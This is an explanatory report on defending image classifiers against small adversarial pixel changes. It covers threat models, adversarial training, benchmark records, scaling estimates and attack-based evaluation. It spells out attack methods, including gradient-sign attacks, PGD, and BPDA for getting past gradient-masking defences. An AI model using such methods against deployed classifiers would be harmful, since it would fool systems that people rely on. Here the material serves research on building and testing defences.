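# Defending image classifiers against tiny pixel changes: what training and proof can guarantee

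## Fixing the task: the image, the allowed changes and the attacker

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the weights, the numbers that control this arithmetic. Someone who knows a classifier's weights can make it return a wrong label by changing every pixel of a picture by an amount too small to notice. Researchers call a picture altered in this way an adversarial example, and they call the ability to withstand such changes adversarial robustness.

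Classifiers are much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images, even when the images are easy. The best classifiers correctly label close to 100% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to resist attacks that shift each pixel value by up to about 3% of the brightness range, and raised the record accuracy under such attacks to 74% (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*).

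### Scores, margin, loss and gradient

A picture enters the network as a list of numbers. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Researchers therefore write the size of a change as a fraction such as 8/255.

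The network turns these numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and far less for everything else. Its margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, is 2. The label is correct when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, so an attacker tries to push the margin below zero.

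Training needs a smoother measure of failure than right or wrong, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = log(1 + the sum, over all wrong classes, of exp(score of that class − score of the true class))

For the cat picture, the loss is about 0.13. If "dog" led by 2 instead, the loss would be about 2.13. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope tells how fast the loss rises as that number increases. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixel values to change the picture so that the loss rises. The same procedure computes both gradients, so attacks take little computation.

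### How small changes add up

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a good network to keep its label after a tiny change to a picture, since such a change does not turn one object into another. To test this, they took a picture and a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would produce that label while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. The search succeeded for every picture they tried on every network they studied. For AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

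Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the pictures hardly readable, but half were still labeled correctly. With adversarial changes of about 0.06 standard deviation, none were. The altered pictures also caused errors in networks that had played no part in making them, so a quirk of one training run could not explain this. A separately trained two-layer network misclassified 48.1% of examples that had an average distortion of 0.14 and were built against a simple linear classifier, but only 5% of pictures with random noise of size 0.3.

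Early guesses blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued nearly the opposite, and their argument needs only school algebra. Take a score that is a plain weighted sum of the pixel values:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An attacker may change each value by at most ε (epsilon). Raising the value xᵢ by ε changes the score by ε times wᵢ. The attacker therefore raises every pixel whose weight is positive and lowers every pixel whose weight is negative, so that each change raises the score. Together these changes give the largest increase possible within the limit, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε times n times the mean absolute weight.

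For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, an attacker can shift the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, even though each pixel value contributes only about 0.0003 on average. If the score is the margin between two classes, the attacker can change the predicted class of any image with a margin below 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights have magnitude 0.01, choosing the sign of each change by coin toss typically shifts the score by about 0.017, roughly 1/55 as much. The attacker's shift also grows with the number of pixels, provided that the weights do not shrink as the image gets larger.

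This is proven for a linear score but is only a hypothesis for a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues supported the hypothesis by attacking networks as if they were linear. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes the gradient once, then moves each pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. At ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels.

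*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, even though it proposed a rival account. Common networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation assumes that an image and its altered version lie on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports instead that many pieces lie between the two, and that the fast gradient direction crosses more of them than a random direction does. The explanation is therefore at best an approximation for deep networks, though the accumulation of thousands of small, aligned shifts remains the best intuition for why tiny changes are enough to fool a classifier. The theory is still unsettled, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is a recent attempt to establish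 how general the weakness is.

### The allowed changes

A defence needs a stated limit on what the attacker may do, since anyone who can repaint the whole picture can turn a cat into a dog. Most work on the problem sets the limit with the L-infinity norm, which measures a change by its largest effect on any single pixel value. The largest size allowed is the radius, ε, and the pictures within reach form the perturbation region:

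region(x, ε) = all pictures x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, for every i

The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. At radius 8/255, a stored value of 200 can become anything from 192 to 208, but a value of 3 can only become 0 to 11, because clipping raises anything below 0 (black) to 0. The allowed images form a box with one dimension for each of the 3,072 pixel values, and the attacker can choose each value independently within its range.

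Other norms give the set of allowed changes a different shape. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values changed. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has size 0.031 in L-infinity, 1.74 in L2, 96.4 in L1 and 3,072 in L0. Switching one value from 0 to 1 has size 1 in all four. An L-infinity limit can therefore allow small changes to every value while ruling out a large change to even one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that the choice of norm should depend on the task, and that counting flipped entries makes more sense when each entry of the input is a yes or a no.

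Most results refer to a handful of datasets and radii.

| Dataset | Content | Numbers per image | Customary L-infinity radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, greyscale | 784 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, ten classes | 3,072 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | Colour photographs, 200 classes | 12,288 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs, 1,000 classes | 150,528 at a common resolution | 4/255 |

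No single argument justifies all these radii. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier has no good reason to react to differences smaller than 1/255 of the range, because digital images often discard them. That argument justifies at most the TinyImageNet radius, since 8/255 is eight times the smallest difference such images can store.

The larger radii depend on a judgement that the changed picture still shows the same thing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and described the region as a stand-in for perceptual similarity. MNIST allows a much larger radius because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and a digit in dark grey on light grey is still legible. With a radius beyond 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture a uniform grey.

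Early work on proofs, which were much harder to carry out, used the smaller radii. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) guaranteed an error below 5.8% on MNIST at radius 0.1, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The usual radii have not changed since. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports results for both MNIST radii, both CIFAR-10 radii and 1/255 for TinyImageNet.

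RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses a radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took their radii from earlier papers, on the understanding that the true label should stay the same throughout the region. The rest of this report depends on that condition, because a classifier is not making a mistake if it changes its answer when the true label has changed. The condition does not always hold. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of strongly attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their label.

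### Why nobody can check every image

A classifier is robust at a given picture if its margin is positive for every picture in the region, or equivalently, if the smallest margin in the region is positive.

That smallest margin is hard to compute. At radius 8/255, each stored value can take 17 settings, from eight below to eight above, or fewer if it lies near black or full brightness. Over 3,072 entries, that gives 17 to the power 3,072, or about 10 to the power 3,780, pictures. A machine checking a billion billion pictures per second since the beginning of the universe would have checked about 10 to the power 36. Even at radius 1/255, there are about 10 to the power 1,466 pictures.

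Random sampling does not make the test reliable either. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, and these may be rarer than one in a billion within the region.

If the score is linear, the weights directly determine the worst corner of the box. This shortcut fails for a neural network because the best way for the attacker to change one pixel depends on how the others change. Croce and colleagues note that finding the exact answer is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so the computation required by every known method grows extremely fast with size in the worst case. In practice, researchers therefore either search for an image that fools the classifier or prove a looser statement that is enough to rule one out.

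### The attacker

Security researchers describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. The usual goal here is to cause any error. In a targeted attack, the attacker must produce a specific wrong label chosen beforehand. This is harder, so surviving only targeted attacks is weaker evidence that a defence works. In some applications, only errors in one direction are a concern. For example, a malware filter that passes a malicious program as harmless does far more damage than one that blocks a harmless program.

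The standard assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and weights, can therefore compute its gradients, and also knows how the defence works. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and may only be able to send pictures and see the answers. Carlini and colleagues defend the white-box assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a small, replaceable key is public. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. White-box testing also measures robustness more accurately because it permits the strongest attacks. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as the reason white-box testing became the most common setting.

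Attacks on one of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show how much the attacker's knowledge of the network matters. The network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks used seven steps of PGD (projected gradient descent), which repeatedly nudges the pixels to raise the loss and clips the image back into the allowed region. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when it used those of an independently trained copy, and to 86.0% when it used those of a version trained only on unaltered images. Testing with only the last of these attacks would have made the defence look almost perfect.

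The attacker edits pixel values directly, after seeing the picture, and may use any amount of computation, but the changed image must stay within the allowed radius. He may not alter the weights or tamper with the training data. Real attackers do not follow such rules, but fixed rules make a claim of robustness testable. The question matters even if there is no attacker, because a determined search that finds no failure within the radius is also evidence that accidental changes of the same size will not cause one.

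### Three accuracies and their order

Papers report three figures for a defended classifier. **Clean accuracy** is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. **Empirical robust accuracy** is the share that it still labels correctly after a stated set of attacks, commonly AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four. **Certified accuracy** is the share that it labels correctly and for which there is a proof that every picture in the region gets the same label. The definition requires a correct label because, as Wong and Kolter observe, a proof that the label stays constant does not show that it is right.

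The quantity that everyone would like to know, true robust accuracy, appears in no paper's results except where attack and proof happen to agree. It is the share of test images that are correct at every point of their region. An attack that succeeds has produced an actual error, so it never condemns a robust image, but it can miss errors that exist. Empirical accuracy is therefore at least as high as the true value. A sound proof never passes an image that can be broken, but the method may fail to find a proof for an image that is in fact robust, and so certified accuracy is at most the true value. Clean accuracy comes out highest, because the unaltered picture belongs to its own region:

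certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean

The gap between attack results and what can be proved varies greatly with how the network was trained. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 with attacked images. Melis and colleagues trained the same design on the same dataset with a method that also aims to make robustness provable.

| Radius | Training | Clean | After attack | Certified |
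|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attacked images (Mao and colleagues) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Aimed at proofs (Melis and colleagues) | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Attacked images (Mao and colleagues) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Aimed at proofs (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

In the bottom row, the true value lies within a range of 0.85 percentage points, or 85 images out of 10,000. In the row above, it could in principle be anything up to 35.93%. The "about 0%" there reflects a failure to prove robustness, not successful attacks. Mao and colleagues gave their verifier 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten images, and it certified none. Croce and colleagues consider the attack figure typically much closer to the true value than the proven one, particularly for networks that weren't trained with proofs in mind, so RobustBench ranks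 classifiers by attack alone. Ordinary training brings the same design to 91.27% clean accuracy, so every network in the table is more robust but makes more errors on unaltered images.

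## Training a classifier on attacked images

Adversarial training attacks the training images while the network is learning and trains it on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used a stronger, multi-step attack instead, and the leading classifiers on RobustBench still build on their method.

### A minimum over a maximum

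Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that any picture in its perturbation region produces:

minimise over the weights: the average, over training images x with label y, of [ the maximum, over x′ in region(x, ε), of loss(x′, y) ]

In practice, training alternates between the attacker's problem, in brackets, and the trainer's minimisation around it. The program takes a batch of one or two thousand images, attacks each one using the current weights, and computes the loss on the attacked versions with their original labels. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower that loss. The next batch needs fresh attacks, because an attacked image that was misclassified with the old weights may not be misclassified with the new ones.

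Nobody can compute the maximum loss exactly, so training uses the worst picture that an attack finds. If an attack on the cat picture reaches a loss of 0.7 but another picture in the region has a loss of 2.1, training uses the picture with the loss of 0.7. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*, adversarial training lowers only a lower bound on the worst loss, so it guarantees nothing. The robust accuracies below were therefore measured by attacking the classifiers.

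### The attack inside the loop

The usual attack in training is PGD. Its name refers to descent because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. After a random start inside the region, it repeats one update:

x′ ← clip( x′ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at x′) )

Here α is the step size, and "clip" moves any value outside the allowed region to the nearest value inside it. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of size 2/255 with a radius of 8/255.

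A pixel with a stored value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, raising the value raises the loss, so the first step takes it to 105 and the second to 107. The third would take it to 109, but clipping returns it to 108, where it stays while the gradient remains positive. The other values in the picture are also changing, which may turn this pixel's gradient negative by the sixth step. The pixel then goes to 106, then 104, and so on until the sign changes again or the value reaches 92. Ten steps of 2 cover a distance of 20, more than the full width of 16, so every pixel can reach either end of its range from any start.

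PGD and the fast gradient sign method both use only the sign of the gradient, so the steepness of the slope doesn't affect the size of the step. The fast gradient sign method would take a single step of 8. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, because a deep network is only roughly linear across the region.

### TRADES and averaged weights

Training only on attacked pictures asks one loss to do two jobs: the network must get the label right, and it must keep the label the same throughout the region. The TRADES loss, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates them:

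TRADES loss = loss(x, y) + β × [ the maximum, over x′ in region(x, ε), of the divergence between p(x) and p(x′) ]

Here p(x) is the list of the network's scores for picture x, converted into probabilities that add up to 1. The divergence is the sum, over all classes, of p(x) × log(p(x) / p(x′)). It is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. The first term uses the unaltered picture and its label. The second term does not use the label, so it penalises any change in the output, even when the original output was wrong.

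For the cat picture that scores 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12 if the other classes are negligible. Suppose the attack changes both scores to 4, which makes both probabilities 0.5. The divergence is about 0.33. With β = 5, the TRADES loss is 0.13 + 5 × 0.33, or about 1.8, whereas the plain loss on the attacked picture would be 0.69. A larger β puts more weight on a stable output relative to a correct one.

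How much β matters depends on the network. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) tried values from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into small patches and computes how they relate to one another. Clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07% as β rose, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed between 70.69% and 71.31% and was highest at β = 3. For WideResNets, the convolutional networks that dominate the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, earlier work found that β = 5 worked best.

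Most recent recipes also average the weights. Alongside the weights that training adjusts, the program keeps a second set, and after every update it moves this set a small fraction of the way towards the current weights:

averaged weights ← 0.995 × averaged weights + 0.005 × current weights

The last few hundred updates dominate this average, which smooths out the noise from single batches. The finished classifier uses the averaged weights. Averaging adds almost no computation.

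### What ten attack steps cost

Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one forward pass is the calculation that turns a picture into scores. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about as much computation as two more passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. An attack step takes two, one to compute the scores and about one more to compute the gradient with respect to the picture alone. Ten attack steps therefore take 20. TRADES also needs one pass on the unaltered picture before the attack, two passes afterwards to compare the attacked and unaltered pictures, and the equivalent of four to compute the gradient for the weights through both of those passes. The total is 27, or nine times as much as ordinary training. Without TRADES, the total is 23, nearly eight times as much.

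Nearly all the extra computation comes from the attack, and it grows with every step added. The steps must run one after another because each starts from the image the previous one produced. A single-step attack would reduce the total to about five forward passes, which is why researchers keep returning to single-step training despite its main defect.

### The collapse of single-step training

Single-step training can work well for many epochs (passes through the training set) and then fail within one. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch. The network still resisted the single-step attack used in training, so the failure did not show in the training loss.

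Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between the last copy saved before the collapse and the first saved after it, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 44% to 11%. Before the collapse, the single-step attack and PGD changed the image in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Afterwards the cosine was 0.00. The single-step attack no longer produced harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on harmless ones. Even three-step PGD didn't reveal the problem, because robust accuracy measured with it was 86%.

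To find out why training does not recover, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and measured training loss and robustness along the way. On the paths recorded after the collapse, the loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training follows the slope of the loss, and because the loss is almost flat along these paths, training does little to move the weights back toward the average.

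The averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan therefore checks robustness on held-out images after each epoch and resets the weights to their average when robustness drops. The reset prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs of a base method that otherwise collapsed half the time, and it gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it slightly outperformed a multi-step reference with about half the computation. The reset does not work for plain single-step training, because the average eventually drifts as well.

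The danger grows with the radius. *Adversarial Training for Free!* reduces the computation needed for training by using each gradient calculation to update both the image and the weights. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares this method with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the free method kept 40.23% accuracy at 8/255 and 28.04% at 12/255, but 0% at 16/255. Ten-step PGD training kept 46.95%, 33.30% and 22.29% at the same radii.

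### Robust overfitting and generated images

Multi-step training avoids the sudden collapse, but past a certain point, robustness on new images gradually declines even as robustness on the training images keeps improving. Researchers call this robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that during ten-step PGD training, accuracy under one of the attacks fell from 46.74% at its best point to 39.90% at the end. Clean accuracy only fell from 83.71% to 83.21%, so someone tracking it alone would have missed the decline in robustness.

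The simplest remedy is to stop training early. The program sets aside some training images, attacks them after each epoch, and keeps the weights that classified the most of them correctly. Stopping early can matter as much as the choice of loss. On RobustBench, the 2018 network from Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and the original TRADES network has 53.08%. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), which studied early stopping, reached 53.42% without TRADES. Its network was twice as wide, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the apparent gain from TRADES came from stopping at the right time.

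CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a large network can learn to resist attacks on those images without becoming robust on others. Training on more images addresses this problem directly. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) trained the same network design with and without additional real photographs. RobustBench lists the network's accuracy on attacked images as 65.87% with the additional photographs and 57.14% without them.

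Researchers later replaced the additional photographs with images generated by diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture emerges. Wu and colleagues drew generated images from a pool of 50 million, varied their share of each batch, and measured accuracy under 40-step PGD.

| Share of generated images | Clean | Under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
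| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Generated images alone gave almost 17 points more robust accuracy than real images alone. The generator learned only from CIFAR-10 photographs, but it supplies endless variations of them, so the classifier rarely trains on the same image often enough to memorise it. Both clean and robust accuracy improved, so at least part of the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Vision transformers benefit especially, because they easily overfit small datasets. The best vision transformer on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, from 2022, has a robust accuracy of 57.58%.

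### The record

The entries below come from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard at radius 8/255, as RobustBench showed it on 2 April 2026.

| Year | Training | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
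| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two numbers in each network's name give its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic design. Successive entries differ in several ways at once, so the table doesn't show which change caused each gain. The most informative comparison is between the 2021 and 2023 entries. The same network gained over four points with half as many generated images, which suggests that the gain came from better images.

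The 2024 entry was still first in April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares every adversarially trained model on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, notes that the newest of those trained models dates from 2024. A variant called MeanSparse at first appeared to do better, with 75.28%, but a stronger attack lowered that to 73.10%.

Wu and colleagues report a higher figure that is not on the leaderboard. Their largest vision transformer, with 302 million weights, reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack (their detailed table has 74.94%). They trained it for 10,000 epochs, equivalent to 500 million pictures, which is as long as Bartoldson and colleagues trained theirs. Training for 2,000 epochs gave 72.17%. The result appears to be the highest published for CIFAR-10 at this radius, but the team ran AutoAttack itself. The MeanSparse correction is a reason to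 wait for an independent test before treating the 1.26-point lead as settled.

CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, which gives the attacker more wrong labels to aim for, many of them close to the right one. The top model on RobustBench on 3 April 2026 had 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy, and it was also trained on 50 million generated images. Wu and colleagues report 44.07% robust and 82.45% clean accuracy.

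ImageNet results use half the radius, 4/255. Singh, Croce and Hein observed that researchers had studied adversarial training thoroughly on small images but hardly at all with ImageNet and modern network designs. The design makes a large difference to accuracy. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report results from *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit, with accuracy under AutoAttack of 34.9% for the convolutional ResNet-50, 43.04% for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and 47.42% for Swin-B, a transformer that relates patches within local windows.

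The best ImageNet model in Bunzel's survey is MeanSparse on the larger Swin-L, with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. Bunzel uses uncorrected AutoAttack values, and stronger attacks lowered MeanSparse's robust accuracy by more than two points on both CIFAR datasets, so the ImageNet figure may also be too high. The model's ranking also comes from a single leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) aims to extend adversarial training to larger models and datasets, because generated images had improved results on CIFAR-10 and larger networks had improved them on ImageNet.

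Adversarial training can also be applied to CLIP-style models, which learn to match pictures with captions and can classify a picture by comparing it with written class names. The attack weakens the match between the picture and its correct class name. Classifying ImageNet pictures is harder for a CLIP-style model that has never trained on ImageNet's labels than for the networks above, so its score does not belong in the same ranking.

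### How far more computation would go

The record has risen with larger networks, more images and better generators. To find out how far this could continue, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The networks saw nearly every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings and varied in quality.

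The study measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images as another network processes them. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match exactly. Across the seven settings, FID ranged from 35.54 to 1.65. The study used more than 200 training runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images. Scaling laws for language models have the same form. With N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, the fit for images of perfect quality is:

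loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images increases. The last term, 0.48, stays the same however large either becomes. The formula adjusts two of the constants for image quality, multiplying 0.48 by (1 + FID)^0.16 and 9.89 by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Poorer images have a higher FID, so they raise the last term and reduce the benefit of adding more images.

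A second fit converts loss into accuracy under 40-step PGD:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss

The record network is a good check on the formula. It has 366 million weights and was trained on 500 million images, and the best generator had an FID of 1.65. The three terms come to about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted loss of about 0.70 and a predicted accuracy of nearly 74%. The measured accuracy was 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a result about a point lower than 40-step PGD.

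The formula also implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and that it was trained on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. According to the formula, as computation increases, network size and the number of images should grow at roughly the same rate.

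With an infinitely large network and unlimited perfect images, the loss is predicted to fall to its floor of 0.48 and accuracy to reach about 90%. With images from the best generator in the study, the floor would be 0.56 and the accuracy limit about 84%. Even with the best split between network size and number of images, ten times the computation removes only about a quarter of the loss above either floor.

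Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy on attacked images at about 90% too. They estimate that a classifier would need roughly 10³⁰ operations to match it, even with unlimited perfect training images. That is about 700 million times the computation used for their record, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. The match is approximate, since the published constants give an accuracy of about 89% for that budget, using a network with nearly 3 trillion weights trained on some 45 trillion images.

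This estimate extends the curve almost nine powers of ten beyond the largest run. Within the range of the study, the curve's form has some support, because the fit predicted results for two generator settings that were not used to produce it. However, it was inaccurate for the worst generator, and the team left out small networks trained on large sets of good images. They also fitted a more complicated formula that covers all seven generator settings. Its floor for perfect images is 0.52, which corresponds to a limit of about 87% under the same conversion. The estimated limit therefore depends on the formula, and no run came close enough to the limit to show which formula is better.

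Perfect image quality is an extrapolation as well, since no generator in the study had an FID below 1.65. Converting loss to accuracy assumes that a straight line fitted to existing networks also holds for far better ones. Part of the floor may also come from the attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues show a test picture of a horse that could pass for a dog after the ten-step attack they use in training. If the attack does the same to some training pictures, their labels no longer fit, and a network cannot learn a consistent rule from them.

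The constants also describe only one family of networks trained with one method. For a WideResNet with as many weights as the largest transformer of Wu and colleagues, trained on as many images of the same quality, the formula predicts about 73% accuracy under 40-step PGD. The transformer reached nearly 75% under the harder AutoAttack, even though it was trained repeatedly on only 50 million different generated images. This small gain of about two points came from a change of design, which the formula does not cover. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that scaling up will not be enough and that substantial progress needs more efficient training methods and better architectures.

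## Testing the defence by attacking it

The accuracies in the previous section depend on the attacks used to measure them. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so testers have to try hard to break a defence before they report that it works.

The tester freezes the weights, fixes the test images, the norm and the radius, and attacks every image that the classifier labels correctly. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack. If two attacks each break 40 of 100 images, and 30 of those are the same, together they break 50, so the robust accuracy is 50%. Averaging the two results would give 60%, a mistake that Croce and colleagues list among the shortcomings of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC. After the standard attacks, the tester looks for signs that they failed for some reason other than the classifier's robustness, and then designs an attack for the particular defence.

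### AutoAttack's four attacks

Teams used to choose the attacks on their own defences, along with the step size and number of steps, and a poor choice made a defence look stronger than it was. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes these choices by running four attacks in turn with fixed settings. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

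The sequence opens with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, applied to the cross-entropy loss. The step size starts at twice the radius, and each step partly continues the previous one. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, then at shorter intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. This catches defences that survived earlier attacks only because someone chose a bad step size.

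APGD then runs again with a different loss, because the cross-entropy loss can fail when the network's scores are large. The cat picture from earlier has a score of 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog". Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 leaves every label the same, so the classifier is exactly as robust as before. But the margin is now 200, and the loss is about exp(−200), which the usual number format rounds to zero along with its gradient. PGD then has no direction to follow. The replacement, the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the scores), avoids this by dividing the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the third-highest score is −3, the ratio is 2/8 before the multiplication and 200/800 after it, which is 0.25 both times.

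The next attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into a chosen wrong class, and succeeds if that change fits within the radius. It searches for the boundary between two classes instead of maximising the loss, so it can succeed on images where both versions of APGD fail.

Square Attack runs last and uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels, checks the classifier's new scores, and keeps the changes that bring the image closer to being misclassified. This is normally less effective than following a gradient, but some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. AutoAttack includes Square Attack because it can still find those examples.

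Croce and Hein found classifiers on which some of the four attacks failed badly, but at least one always worked well. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) summarises the first study, which retested 49 deterministic defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points in 13 cases and 30 points in eight. AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests had on average, so the difference came mainly from better attacks.

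### Gradient masking

A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose a defence rounds every stored pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network receives it. A value of 117 becomes 112, as do values slightly above or below it. The gradient is therefore zero for this pixel and almost every other, so PGD stays where it started. Yet an attacker who raises the value from 117 to 121, using half of the allowed change of 8, changes the rounded value by 16, from 112 to 128.

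To get past this defence, an attacker keeps the rounding when computing the scores but ignores it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient only approximates the true slope, but it points in a useful direction. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

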